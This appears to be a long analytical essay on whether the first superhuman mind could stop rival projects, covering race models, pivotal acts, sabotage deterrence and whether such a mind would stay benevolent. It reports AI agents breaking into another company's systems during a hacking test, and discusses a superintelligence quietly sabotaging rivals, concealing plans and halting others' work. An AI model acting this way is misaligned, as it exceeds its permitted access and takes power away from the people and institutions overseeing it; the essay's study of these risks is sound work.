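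The nuclear case counts against the idea that a powerful weapon automatically gives its first owner control over everyone else. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, mainly because a superhuman mind could search for rival projects, which an atomic bomb can't do. The CIA already had reports pointing to a large Soviet programme, but its analysts failed to put them together correctly. A superhuman mind would presumably be much better at this work. It could compare shipping records with geological surveys, judge which were more likely to be wrong, and do this for thousands of suspected projects at once.

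A superintelligence might also have better ways of stopping a rival. American leaders could try embargoes and diplomacy, and their only other option was a war that might kill millions. A superintelligence might be able to sabotage a project quietly, hire away its staff or persuade its sponsors to give up, which would make Sandberg's fourth condition easier for a benevolent mind to meet. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against people who expect them, and a rival can keep a computer disconnected from every network.

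Followers would also gain more from theft than they did with the atomic bomb. A spy who stole the bomb's design still had to deliver it to a country that could mine uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. If the first mind is software, someone who steals a copy needs only enough computers to run it, so the leader's advantage could disappear in a day.

The first mind might also have more to watch for. Uranium mines and reactors are large, and even those were hard to find. If superintelligence needs enormous data centres, the first mind should be able to locate most of them. But if it shows that much less hardware is enough, as McCluskey's argument about slow early superintelligences would allow, it might have to police ordinary computers too.

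The Americans kept improving the atomic bomb, but better bombs did not make their researchers smarter. If a superintelligence can improve the mind that does the research, a follower might spend four years repeating everything the leader had done and find the leader much further ahead than before. Vinge and his critics disagreed about whether this would happen.

### A lone superintelligence in an economy

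In their comments for the 1998 feature, More and Hanson both doubted that one mind could get far enough ahead to stop the rest. More accepted that human-level AI would arrive some day, but questioned whether it would quickly lead to something far more intelligent. Humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves much smarter. An AI might think faster than any one researcher, but a community of researchers can divide the work.

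Max More also doubted that a superintelligence could change the world quickly by itself. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines that worked at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity noticeably improved, because they first had to reorganize around the technology. He expected what he called "a Surge, not a Singularity", with superintelligences becoming part of a larger economy that they could speed up but not replace.

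In one of the posts that Finney and colleagues preserve, Damien Sullivan argued that companies are already superhuman in an important sense, since they can build aircraft and software that no single person fully understands. The usual comparison with a single person is therefore misleading, because the first superhuman mind would have to outdo whole organizations using the best AI available to them.

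Vinge replied to a similar objection from the physicist Gregory Benford, who thought that anyone who transcended would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge found it plausible that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. Bostrom, in the same feature, expected superintelligence to lead quickly to mature nanotechnology, with machines that could build almost anything from the molecular level up. Max More had allowed for such an exception, but only if nanotechnology and robotics came first. A superintelligence's ability to stop the rest would therefore depend largely on how long it needed other people's factories. Until it had its own, those people could refuse to work for it, and it would have to conceal its plans or offer them something they wanted.

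Hanson doubted that an engineer could make itself 1% smarter, use the extra intelligence to make the next 1% come sooner, and continue this way without limit. He argued that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but the value of further schooling eventually falls. Better tools had made chip engineers more productive for decades, but progress in chips hadn't accelerated because the design problems had also become harder. Faster thinking might lower the cost of some kinds of production and cause a single jump in output, but the economy wouldn't necessarily grow faster afterward.

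Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, describes a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience limits the rate of return on investment, and a fast mode, in which the limit is how much wealth the world has to invest. He thought historical trends might carry the world into the fast mode in about a century and a half. A new technology could bring this forward only by greatly raising the rate of return. This analysis doesn't rule out very fast growth, and it reveals little about who would own the result. But an investor trying to reach the fast mode alone would have only a small part of the world's wealth, and everyone else could invest in the same opportunity.

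Sandberg suspected that a small group could not get far ahead in every field, since advanced projects need specialists from many of them. He asked how large a group would have to be to keep developing indefinitely without outside help, and guessed somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. A superintelligence that could copy itself might supply all of those specialists, so his estimate may not apply to it, though it would still apply to the humans trying to build the first one.

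### What happens when innovations spread

Sandberg had tried to calculate whether sharing would keep a leader in check. In his February 1998 post to the Extropians list, he gave each of N players a level of advancement, Y, and supposed that it changed as follows:

Y′ₙ = kYₙ + l(ΣYᵢ − NmYₙ)

The rate at which a player advances alone is k, the rate at which advances spread between players is l, and m is what a player loses by sharing. Subtracting one player's equation from another's shows that the gap between them grows at the rate k − lmN. If a player loses nothing by sharing, as when someone publishes a discovery on the internet, the gap grows at the full rate k, however much the leader helps the others. Sandberg concluded that differences would probably increase as the singularity approached.

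This is true of the absolute gap. Under the same equations, the relative gap, measured as a share of everyone's combined total, shrinks at the rate lN, whatever the cost of sharing, because the total grows faster than the gap. Suppose there are two players, at 2 and 1, with k at 10% a year, l at 5% and no cost of sharing. After ten years they are at about 12.4 and 9.7. The gap has grown from 1 to 2.7, but the leader has gone from twice as advanced as the other player to only 28% more advanced.

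The relative gap is probably more important for stopping rivals, since they improve their defences too. But if some fixed level of ability is enough to disable every other project, the leader only has to reach it first. The leader can also reduce l by keeping its discoveries secret, though it would then lose useful ideas that others might have shared with it. Sandberg saw secretly planned jumps ahead as a powerful destabilizing force. Without such a jump, many weaker players could form an alliance against the strongest.

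### Self-improvement and the debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued that a single project could produce an AI that improved its own design and left the rest of the world behind, perhaps within weeks or even hours. He thought economic history was a poor guide to this because human brains had stayed much the same while the technology they produced improved, whereas each improvement to a self-improving AI would go into the system making the next one. He expected such a process either to run out quickly or to explode, because a steady, moderate rise would require the returns to diminish at just the right rate.

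Hanson asked why this should happen inside one project. He thought a capable mind needs an enormous stock of knowledge and skills, and that many teams would build it up and trade parts of it, so a few clever ideas about the structure of minds would not be enough to beat everybody else. Great accelerations in the past, such as farming and industry, had benefited those who started early, but others had copied them. Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs might be unable to use each other's knowledge, and that an AI able to do its own research would have much less need to trade.

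A simple equation makes it easier to see what they disagreed about. Let y be a project's ability, and suppose that it improves at the rate dy/dt = c × yᵖ, where c is a constant and p is how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Now take two projects with the same c and p, one of which starts with 10% more ability:

- If p is 1/2, both keep improving, but the follower gets closer and closer to the leader in relative terms.
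- If p is 1, both grow exponentially and the leader stays exactly 10% ahead.
- If p is 2, growth becomes so fast that y reaches infinity at a definite date. If the follower would get there in ten years, the leader gets there in about nine years and one month. At that moment the follower has only eleven times the ability it started with.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before that date. But the last case shows how a modest early lead could become overwhelming without any secret breakthrough. Hanson's examples are reasons to think that p is no greater than 1, since improvements get harder as the easy ones run out. Yudkowsky replies that the improvers in those examples were not themselves being redesigned.

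Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed a range of growth models and concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. That result supports Yudkowsky on speed more than on whether there would be a single winner. If p is only 1.1 in the example above, y still reaches infinity, but the leader gets there about five weeks before the follower instead of eleven months. By then the follower has also grown enormously. The follower would be left helpless only if returns increased strongly or the leader acted very quickly.

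The equation also leaves out any exchange between the projects. Hanson's case depends on this exchange, which can be hard to prevent. Staff change jobs, researchers publish, and a product that anyone can use gives competitors some idea of what is possible.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

So far, no AI developer has kept a long public lead. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of leader on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader lasted about seven weeks before another model replaced it. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind. By comparison, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years.

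These figures fit Hanson's picture of shared progress better than Yudkowsky's picture of a project that suddenly pulls away. But seven weeks is how long a model stays in first place, not how many weeks ahead it is. An index of this kind also depends on models that outsiders can test, so it can miss a stronger one that a company keeps for its own research, and it wouldn't show the kind of secret jump that worried Sandberg until too late.

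Small leads today don't rule out a large one later, because a lead that stays the same in months can become much larger in ability if everyone starts to improve faster. Suppose a follower stays four months behind. If ability doubles every two years, the pace Hanson once considered for the whole economy, the leader is only about 12% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 165,000 times as capable.

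Billy Brown, whom Sandberg (1999) quoted in a post to the Extropians list, made a similar argument about nanotechnology. He supposed that engineers would learn to automate design well before anyone built the first assembler, a machine that can make things molecule by molecule. The first power to use assemblers militarily would then probably lead by only a few weeks, but he thought that would be enough to leave the second hopelessly outmatched. His argument requires the designs to be ready and the factories to work almost at once. If the leader still has to test each weapon and wait for materials, a few weeks' lead may give it little advantage.

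Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists advances such as jet aircraft, radar, satellite reconnaissance, unmanned drones and the atomic bomb. A project with an extreme lead might go through a comparable series of inventions before anyone else, and would then face its rivals roughly as a modern air force would face one from the 1920s. It could probably defeat them, though it would first have to find them.

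The leading mind might not have long to stop the others. In the example where ability doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable as its closest follower, but that follower will reach the leader's current level in four months. Every other project will reach that level later, unless the leader stops it first. The leader will have kept improving, so it may still be able to win a direct conflict, but its opponent would also be far superhuman and would have known for months that someone might try to stop it.

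## Whether the front-runner could afford to wait

The hope's third premise is that neither the first superhuman mind nor its builders would lose the lead by taking their time. Before that mind exists, the front-runner is a company or a state, which needs time to make sure the mind it is building is safe. Afterwards, the mind itself needs time to decide what to do about everybody else. If it has only months to deal with its rivals, its builders may have had even less time to check it.

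### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the first of these periods as a race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

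A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if any AI causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. The rival can then do one of two things:

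- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so the rival's average payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and its average payoff is almost s − D.

Overtaking is better for the rival if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as s being greater than D/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety no higher than

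min(1, D/e)

before the rival gains by racing. This matches the paper's result for open information.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The rival then gets 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) by letting the leader win and at most 0.3 by overtaking. If the leader tried to raise its safety to 0.6, the rival would race, because it would get 0.36 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking.

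Suppose that full precautions take ten months and that a team finishes one month sooner for each month of precautions it skips. A two-month lead is then a D of 0.2. With that lead, the front-runner can take two months of precautions against a bitter enemy without being overtaken. It can take five against a rival with an enmity of 0.4, because that rival would rather accept the leader's success than take the extra risk of overtaking.

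Halving the enmity between competitors helps as much as doubling the front-runner's lead, and it may be easier. OpenAI once had a reputation for a multiyear head start, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*, but by 2026 its rivals had caught up. Vinge thought that humans had evolved to see competition as deadlier than it needs to be, since today's losers can often copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. But a front-runner that plans to hold everyone else back takes that option away from the losers.

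### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared teams that know different amounts. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than willingness to take risks. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
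|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak gains a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader has to cut back on safety when the runner-up is close.

When enmity is 1, it is safer for teams to know only their own capability. Knowing every team's capability can be safer when enmity is lower and skill matters little, as in the table's second row.

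This finding is awkward for a leader who wants to hold others back, because the leader has to know what its rivals are doing. If the rivals can also see how far ahead the leader is, the race may become more dangerous before the leader can stop anyone. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might do better to keep some knowledge private, but noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

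Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. When teams know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67%, because the average gap between first and second place halves. But when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters enough, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

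### What the model leaves out

The paper lists several ways its model simplifies a race. Teams might have only a rough idea of each other's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, or be unsure how safe their own precautions make them. They might also adjust to each other gradually, whereas the model assumes they are already at the point where no team can gain by changing its safety.

In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader argued that developers already have some incentive to be safe, because an AI may need some safety to work in the real world at all. The reader also proposed adding a government regulator. If a regulator forced both teams to keep their safety at 0.7 or higher, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could choose a safety of about 0.9, because the rival could overtake it only by breaking the rule. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to about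 10%, even at an enmity of 1.

The model also assumes that the winner takes everything. If superintelligences join a larger economy, as Max More expected, coming second is much less of a loss, so there is less reason to cut corners. The rival in the model can only race or stay behind, and can't negotiate with the leader or attack it.

### How rivals react to a plan to hold them back

A front-runner that plans to stop everyone else can increase enmity, because rivals who expect to be shut down gain little from its success. If such a plan raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, a front-runner with a lead of 0.2 would have to cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.25.

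Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, made a similar argument without algebra. He was responding to people who wanted the first team with a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) to shut down all other AGI projects by force, for example by hacking into competitors' computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware.

Critch argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Staff change jobs, so other companies will hear about it. They will fear losing all influence over the future and may fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong. Both fears give them reasons to race harder and take more risks.

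He also expected trouble inside the team, which would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. As the team grew, its members would start to distrust each other. Once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company.

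A front-runner with kind intentions would have most of these problems too. Its rivals couldn't inspect its motives, and it would need employees willing to override others for the greater good.

Critch agreed that if the world lets other AGI projects continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction. But he didn't think the first team had to stop them itself. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and it can show these to neutral outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He even wanted humanity to have tools for disabling dangerous computers in an emergency, as long as AGI developers weren't the ones planning to build them.

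Some readers doubted that the outsiders would act. One replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. Another suspected that many supporters of a pivotal act already thought it was unlikely to succeed, but thought regulation was even less likely to work.

Yudkowsky questioned whether Critch's alternative was any gentler. Critch had given the example of states and companies jointly building a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down rogue AIs. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what they would do to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than his own example, burning all the specialized chips that AI runs on, mainly because it was vaguer.

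Another commenter there argued that careful projects will already be slower than careless ones, so any unnecessary step that slows them further could be disastrous. They compared this with American regulators banning COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but allowed far more harm from a lack of testing. They also suggested a less destructive pivotal act: a team could use AGI to create uploads and run thousands of very fast copies of its best thinkers. The copies could watch other projects and step in before one became dangerous.

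These replies give reasons to think somebody may have to stop the other projects, but they don't show that planning to do so is harmless. If Critch's critics are right that it may be necessary and he is right about how such plans affect rivals, a front-runner has a strong motive to keep its plan secret, and any leak will then look like proof of bad intentions.

### The expectation of sabotage

Rivals may also attack the front-runner's project. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before the rival could turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

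Good intentions would not protect the front-runner. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) observes that an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even allies might be alarmed, because the front-runner could lose control of its AI and endanger them.

Sabotage also looks feasible at present. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that hostile states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A front-runner could protect itself better, but the effort would slow it down, so it might lose its lead either to an attack or to the time spent preventing one.

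Critics doubt that the threat would stop anyone. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, objected that this is very late to react. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) also says a project could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* both question whether states could see each other's progress clearly enough.

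MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project more often than it ends one. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can restore an earlier version if someone damages the model. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued at a slower pace.

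Hendrycks and Khoja quote a further problem raised by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage ends up roughly where a successful attack would have left it, so it may as well carry on and take the chance that its rivals' attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the project continues, because it may push a state towards less risky methods and make it spend resources on defence. They think a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They also argue that red lines can be somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example is weak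 support, because rivals could have many other reasons for leaving the grid alone.

Sabotage may matter even if it only delays the front-runner. An attack that sets it back three months can wipe out a two-month lead. The threat of sabotage therefore affects when it is safe to wait. Rivals have less reason to attack a front-runner that visibly stops before automating its research. If it stops afterwards to check its work, the longer it waits, the more time they have to attack.

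Deterrence also needs rivals to see each other's projects, and in the race model this visibility increases the danger. But teams in the model can't punish each other. If they could, this visibility might help them enforce an agreement to go slowly.

### What front-runners have promised and done

A leader would have more time if its closest rival dropped out of the race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. In the race model, this promise reduces OpenAI's enmity towards such a project to zero. If OpenAI were the only rival, the leader could then take every precaution, however small its lead.

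The promise applied only if OpenAI was behind, and it left OpenAI to judge which projects were value-aligned. The company planned to work out the details case by case. Still, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, together with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI no longer promised to step aside, although the charter remained on its website. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has little reason to help one careful project finish first.

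Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more powerful models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition closely resembles the race model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. It is reasonable for one company, since a pause may do no good if someone less careful takes the lead. But if every company adopts it, none will pause while the race is close, and the race has recently been very close.

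Even so, both companies paused some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and its post "Path to Astra" says that it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

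These pauses show that a front-runner can stop some of its work for weeks despite competition and without a treaty, at least after a frightening incident and when its main competitor is slowing down too. The hopeful scenario may require a front-runner to wait much longer, and to do so before anything has gone wrong and while its competitors carry on.

Waiting for safety reasons can also cost a company money, and it may help a rival raise the money it needs to catch up. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported that OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026 because of safety concerns, which could give Anthropic more room for its own stock-market debut.

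Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to address this problem in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 12 September 2026. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The other two steps would let a company slow down without falling behind, but Anthropic can't take them alone.

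Altman agreed that the frontier needed to be paced and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that the evaluators had begun a first phase of work, directed by four outside organizations. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In the race model, one capable rival that refuses to slow down can limit everyone else's safety.

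### Once the first has transcended

Waiting might become easier after the first mind exists. In the race model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity can choose total safety without losing the race, and a rapid intelligence explosion might produce a lead that large. But the builders have to check the mind's goals before it transcends, when they may be only weeks or months ahead.

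The first mind would have to decide quickly whether to stop its closest follower, even if it could then take decades to decide when to let the others through. A mind that thought a million times faster than a human, like the one in Vinge's argument about confinement, would experience a four-month lead as more than 300,000 years, enough time to consider every argument for and against holding others back. But it couldn't speed up the people whose reactions it wanted to observe, and a follower might soon think just as fast.

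The first mind might therefore stop everyone briefly and use the delay to decide whether a longer one was justified. This is probably the most defensible way to act under time pressure, because the mind could still let the others go ahead later. But the people it stopped could not know that the delay was temporary, so they would have good reason to resist while they still could.

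## Whether the first would be benevolent and stay so

People would have less reason to resist the first superhuman mind if they could tell that it meant well. The fourth premise of the hope is that this mind cares about everyone and will still care after it changes itself. A mind that began as a person would start with human motives, which are familiar even though nobody designed them. A machine's motives would depend on how its makers built and trained it.

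### An enhanced human

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, because humans could take part in it themselves, but he couldn't convince himself that it was. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because evolution has left humans inclined to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one descended from animals that fought with teeth and claws.

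But evolution also gave people sympathy, parental love and a sense of fairness. A machine built from scratch would lack both these and the rivalry unless its makers supplied them. Vinge's worry is therefore a better reason to distrust an enhanced human than to prefer a machine. Most people also restrain their rivalry partly because they need other people's help and fear their anger, but the first transcendee might soon need nobody's help.

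In Bostrom's "transcending upload" scenario, an uploaded mind stops everyone else from uploading and shapes the world to its own preferences. He classified this as a "shriek", his term for a future in which some posthuman civilization exists but achieves only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable. He thought a world that reflected one egoist's preferences would, at worst, have negative value. He considered shrieks as a group substantially probable but gave no number.

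The upload might become an egoist only after it is enhanced. Bostrom assumed that a successful upload keeps the original person's memories, skills and values, but someone then has to enhance it. Faster hardware would leave the structure of the mind unchanged, although nobody could keep up a conversation with an upload that thought much faster than everyone else. Streamlining its architecture would change that structure, and nobody knows which changes would make a person cleverer without also making them colder. The upload might be the only one able to judge the results, and if it had become colder, it might consider that an improvement.

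Vinge saw a similar problem in living forever. He argued that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person, so an immortal mind has to grow. He then asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough could have for the mind it used to be. If it lost sympathy for its earlier self, it could easily lose sympathy for everyone who still resembled that self. Growth doesn't always have this effect, since adults outgrow children's interests and still love children. But adults evolved to care about children, and are only somewhat more capable than they are.

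### What power does to ordinary people

Psychologists have tried to measure whether power makes people behave worse. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the others have no say. The first experiment had 478 participants at a Swiss business school, and the experimenters chose 162 of them at random as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision that affected followers sitting in the same room.

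A leader could keep the default payments or give up a little so that the followers gained more. A selfish leader could take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60 points in total. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and cost the followers 180. The experimenters estimated these chances that a leader would choose selfishly:

| | One follower | Three followers |
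|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through three stages of five decisions each. Beforehand, everyone voted on what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% endorsed the selfish option, and the experimenters told the leaders this. Every leader started with one follower. In the second stage, 72 of them received two more followers, and in the third stage the same 72 could also choose the very selfish option.

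Most of the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. Of those who said this and then gained power, 19% made no selfish choices in the last two stages, compared with 47% of those who did not gain power. For leaders whose power grew, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. For the others, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

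Bendahan and colleagues also gave the participants a personality test. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the experimenters found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power. That effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) drew on this result to propose that power corrupts people by making them feel entitled, especially if their testosterone is high.

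These results count against choosing the first transcendee for honesty. But the experiments changed the leaders' temptations as well as their power. The ratio between the leader's gain and the followers' total loss stayed the same, so when a leader took an extra 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. The fourth option tripled the prize. In the first experiment, leaders with four options also had two selfish choices instead of one, so a leader who chose at random would have been selfish 50% of the time instead of 33%.

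Power may therefore have given leaders better reasons to be selfish without changing their characters. The difference matters because a superhuman mind might already have everything money could buy, so temptation would be less of a danger than a change of character, but the experiments can't separate the two.

Other evidence that power corrupts is weaker than it once seemed. Bendahan and colleagues cited research suggesting that power makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat a 2006 study of this effect. Bendahan and colleagues also cited work by Piff and colleagues that linked high status to unethical behaviour. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* retested part of that work, and in its first study, people of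 higher status reported less unethical behaviour.

Many experiments on power "prime" people to feel powerful, for example by asking them to remember a time when they had power, rather than giving them any. In the first two studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, common primes failed to make people feel significantly more powerful, so those studies provide little evidence about power either way. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues reviewed 70 close replications of social priming experiments in general. Only 17% found a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

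Bendahan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their leaders real control over real money. But even real power doesn't make people more selfish in every way. *When those who know do share* reports five experiments, with 1,305 participants in total, in which power did not make people less willing to share what they knew.

None of these participants became more intelligent, and all of them went back to living among equals. A machine would have no testosterone, and the record of autocrats is a closer match for the scale of power involved. Still, the dictator games suggest that people's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they will do. Even among leaders who gained no power, 53% of those who had rejected the selfish option chose it at least once in the last two stages.

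### Doubts among OpenAI's founders

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. His message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails from their later court case. The two men founded OpenAI with several others in 2015. By 2017, the founders were deciding who should run it, and some had begun to distrust each other as well as Google.

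Two of the founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that September to warn that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiations had shown how much absolute control mattered to him.

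Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces more of the message. Musk had said he hated being a chief executive but needed the job so that everyone would know he was in charge. Sutskever and Brockman feared that as the company approached AGI, he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary", meaning that he might change his mind even if he sincerely intended to give it up.

Musk had also told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. If they were right, threatening to resign would have less effect just when they most needed it to work. They reminded Musk of his own worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship".

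They had doubts about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations. They asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

The emails are evidence of what two founders feared, and both had a personal stake in the negotiations. In OpenAI's own account, Musk left after failing to get majority ownership and full control, but the company published it while defending itself against his lawsuit. Neither source can show what Musk or Altman would have done with an AGI. But Sutskever and Brockman had worked with both men and shared their stated aim of making the future good, and they still could not convince themselves that either could be trusted. The rest of the world would know much less about the first transcendee than they knew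 about Musk and Altman.

### A machine with its makers' values

In his comment for the 1998 Extropy Online feature, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He also thought it would keep its most fundamental values. He regarded the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and choose a worthier purpose as at most true of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

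Bostrom suggested that the future might therefore follow one of a small number of "tracks". The values of the most influential people at the time of the first superintelligence would determine which one. The world would then move towards whatever state contained the most of what those people valued.

Even if this is right, a machine with its creators' values is benevolent only if its creators are. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to form a repressive world government. A loyal machine could help its owners carry out a coup. The fourth premise therefore requires creators who care about everyone and avoid serious mistakes.

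Yudkowsky had argued that the creators' values need not matter. In December 1998, Bostrom told him he felt fairly sure that it would be right to postpone the singularity by a year if doing so would dramatically improve everyone's chance of surviving it. Yudkowsky answered that if human survival was the moral goal, superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning, so people should leave the decision to them. He admitted that it would be a serious problem if superintelligences weren't bound by morality, but wrote, "I don't see any way of finding this out short of trying it."

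Yudkowsky was not assuming that a moral superintelligence would side with humans. In another message that day, he said he couldn't decide whether someone who could have saved the Neanderthals from extermination by early modern humans should have done so.

Yudkowsky's *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how he lost confidence in this view. In 1997 he believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right and understand it better than humans could, though he later decided that he had confused what is right with an argument that would persuade every possible mind. By 2000 he thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was right at all, and therefore that nobody could have a legitimate reason to fight over it.

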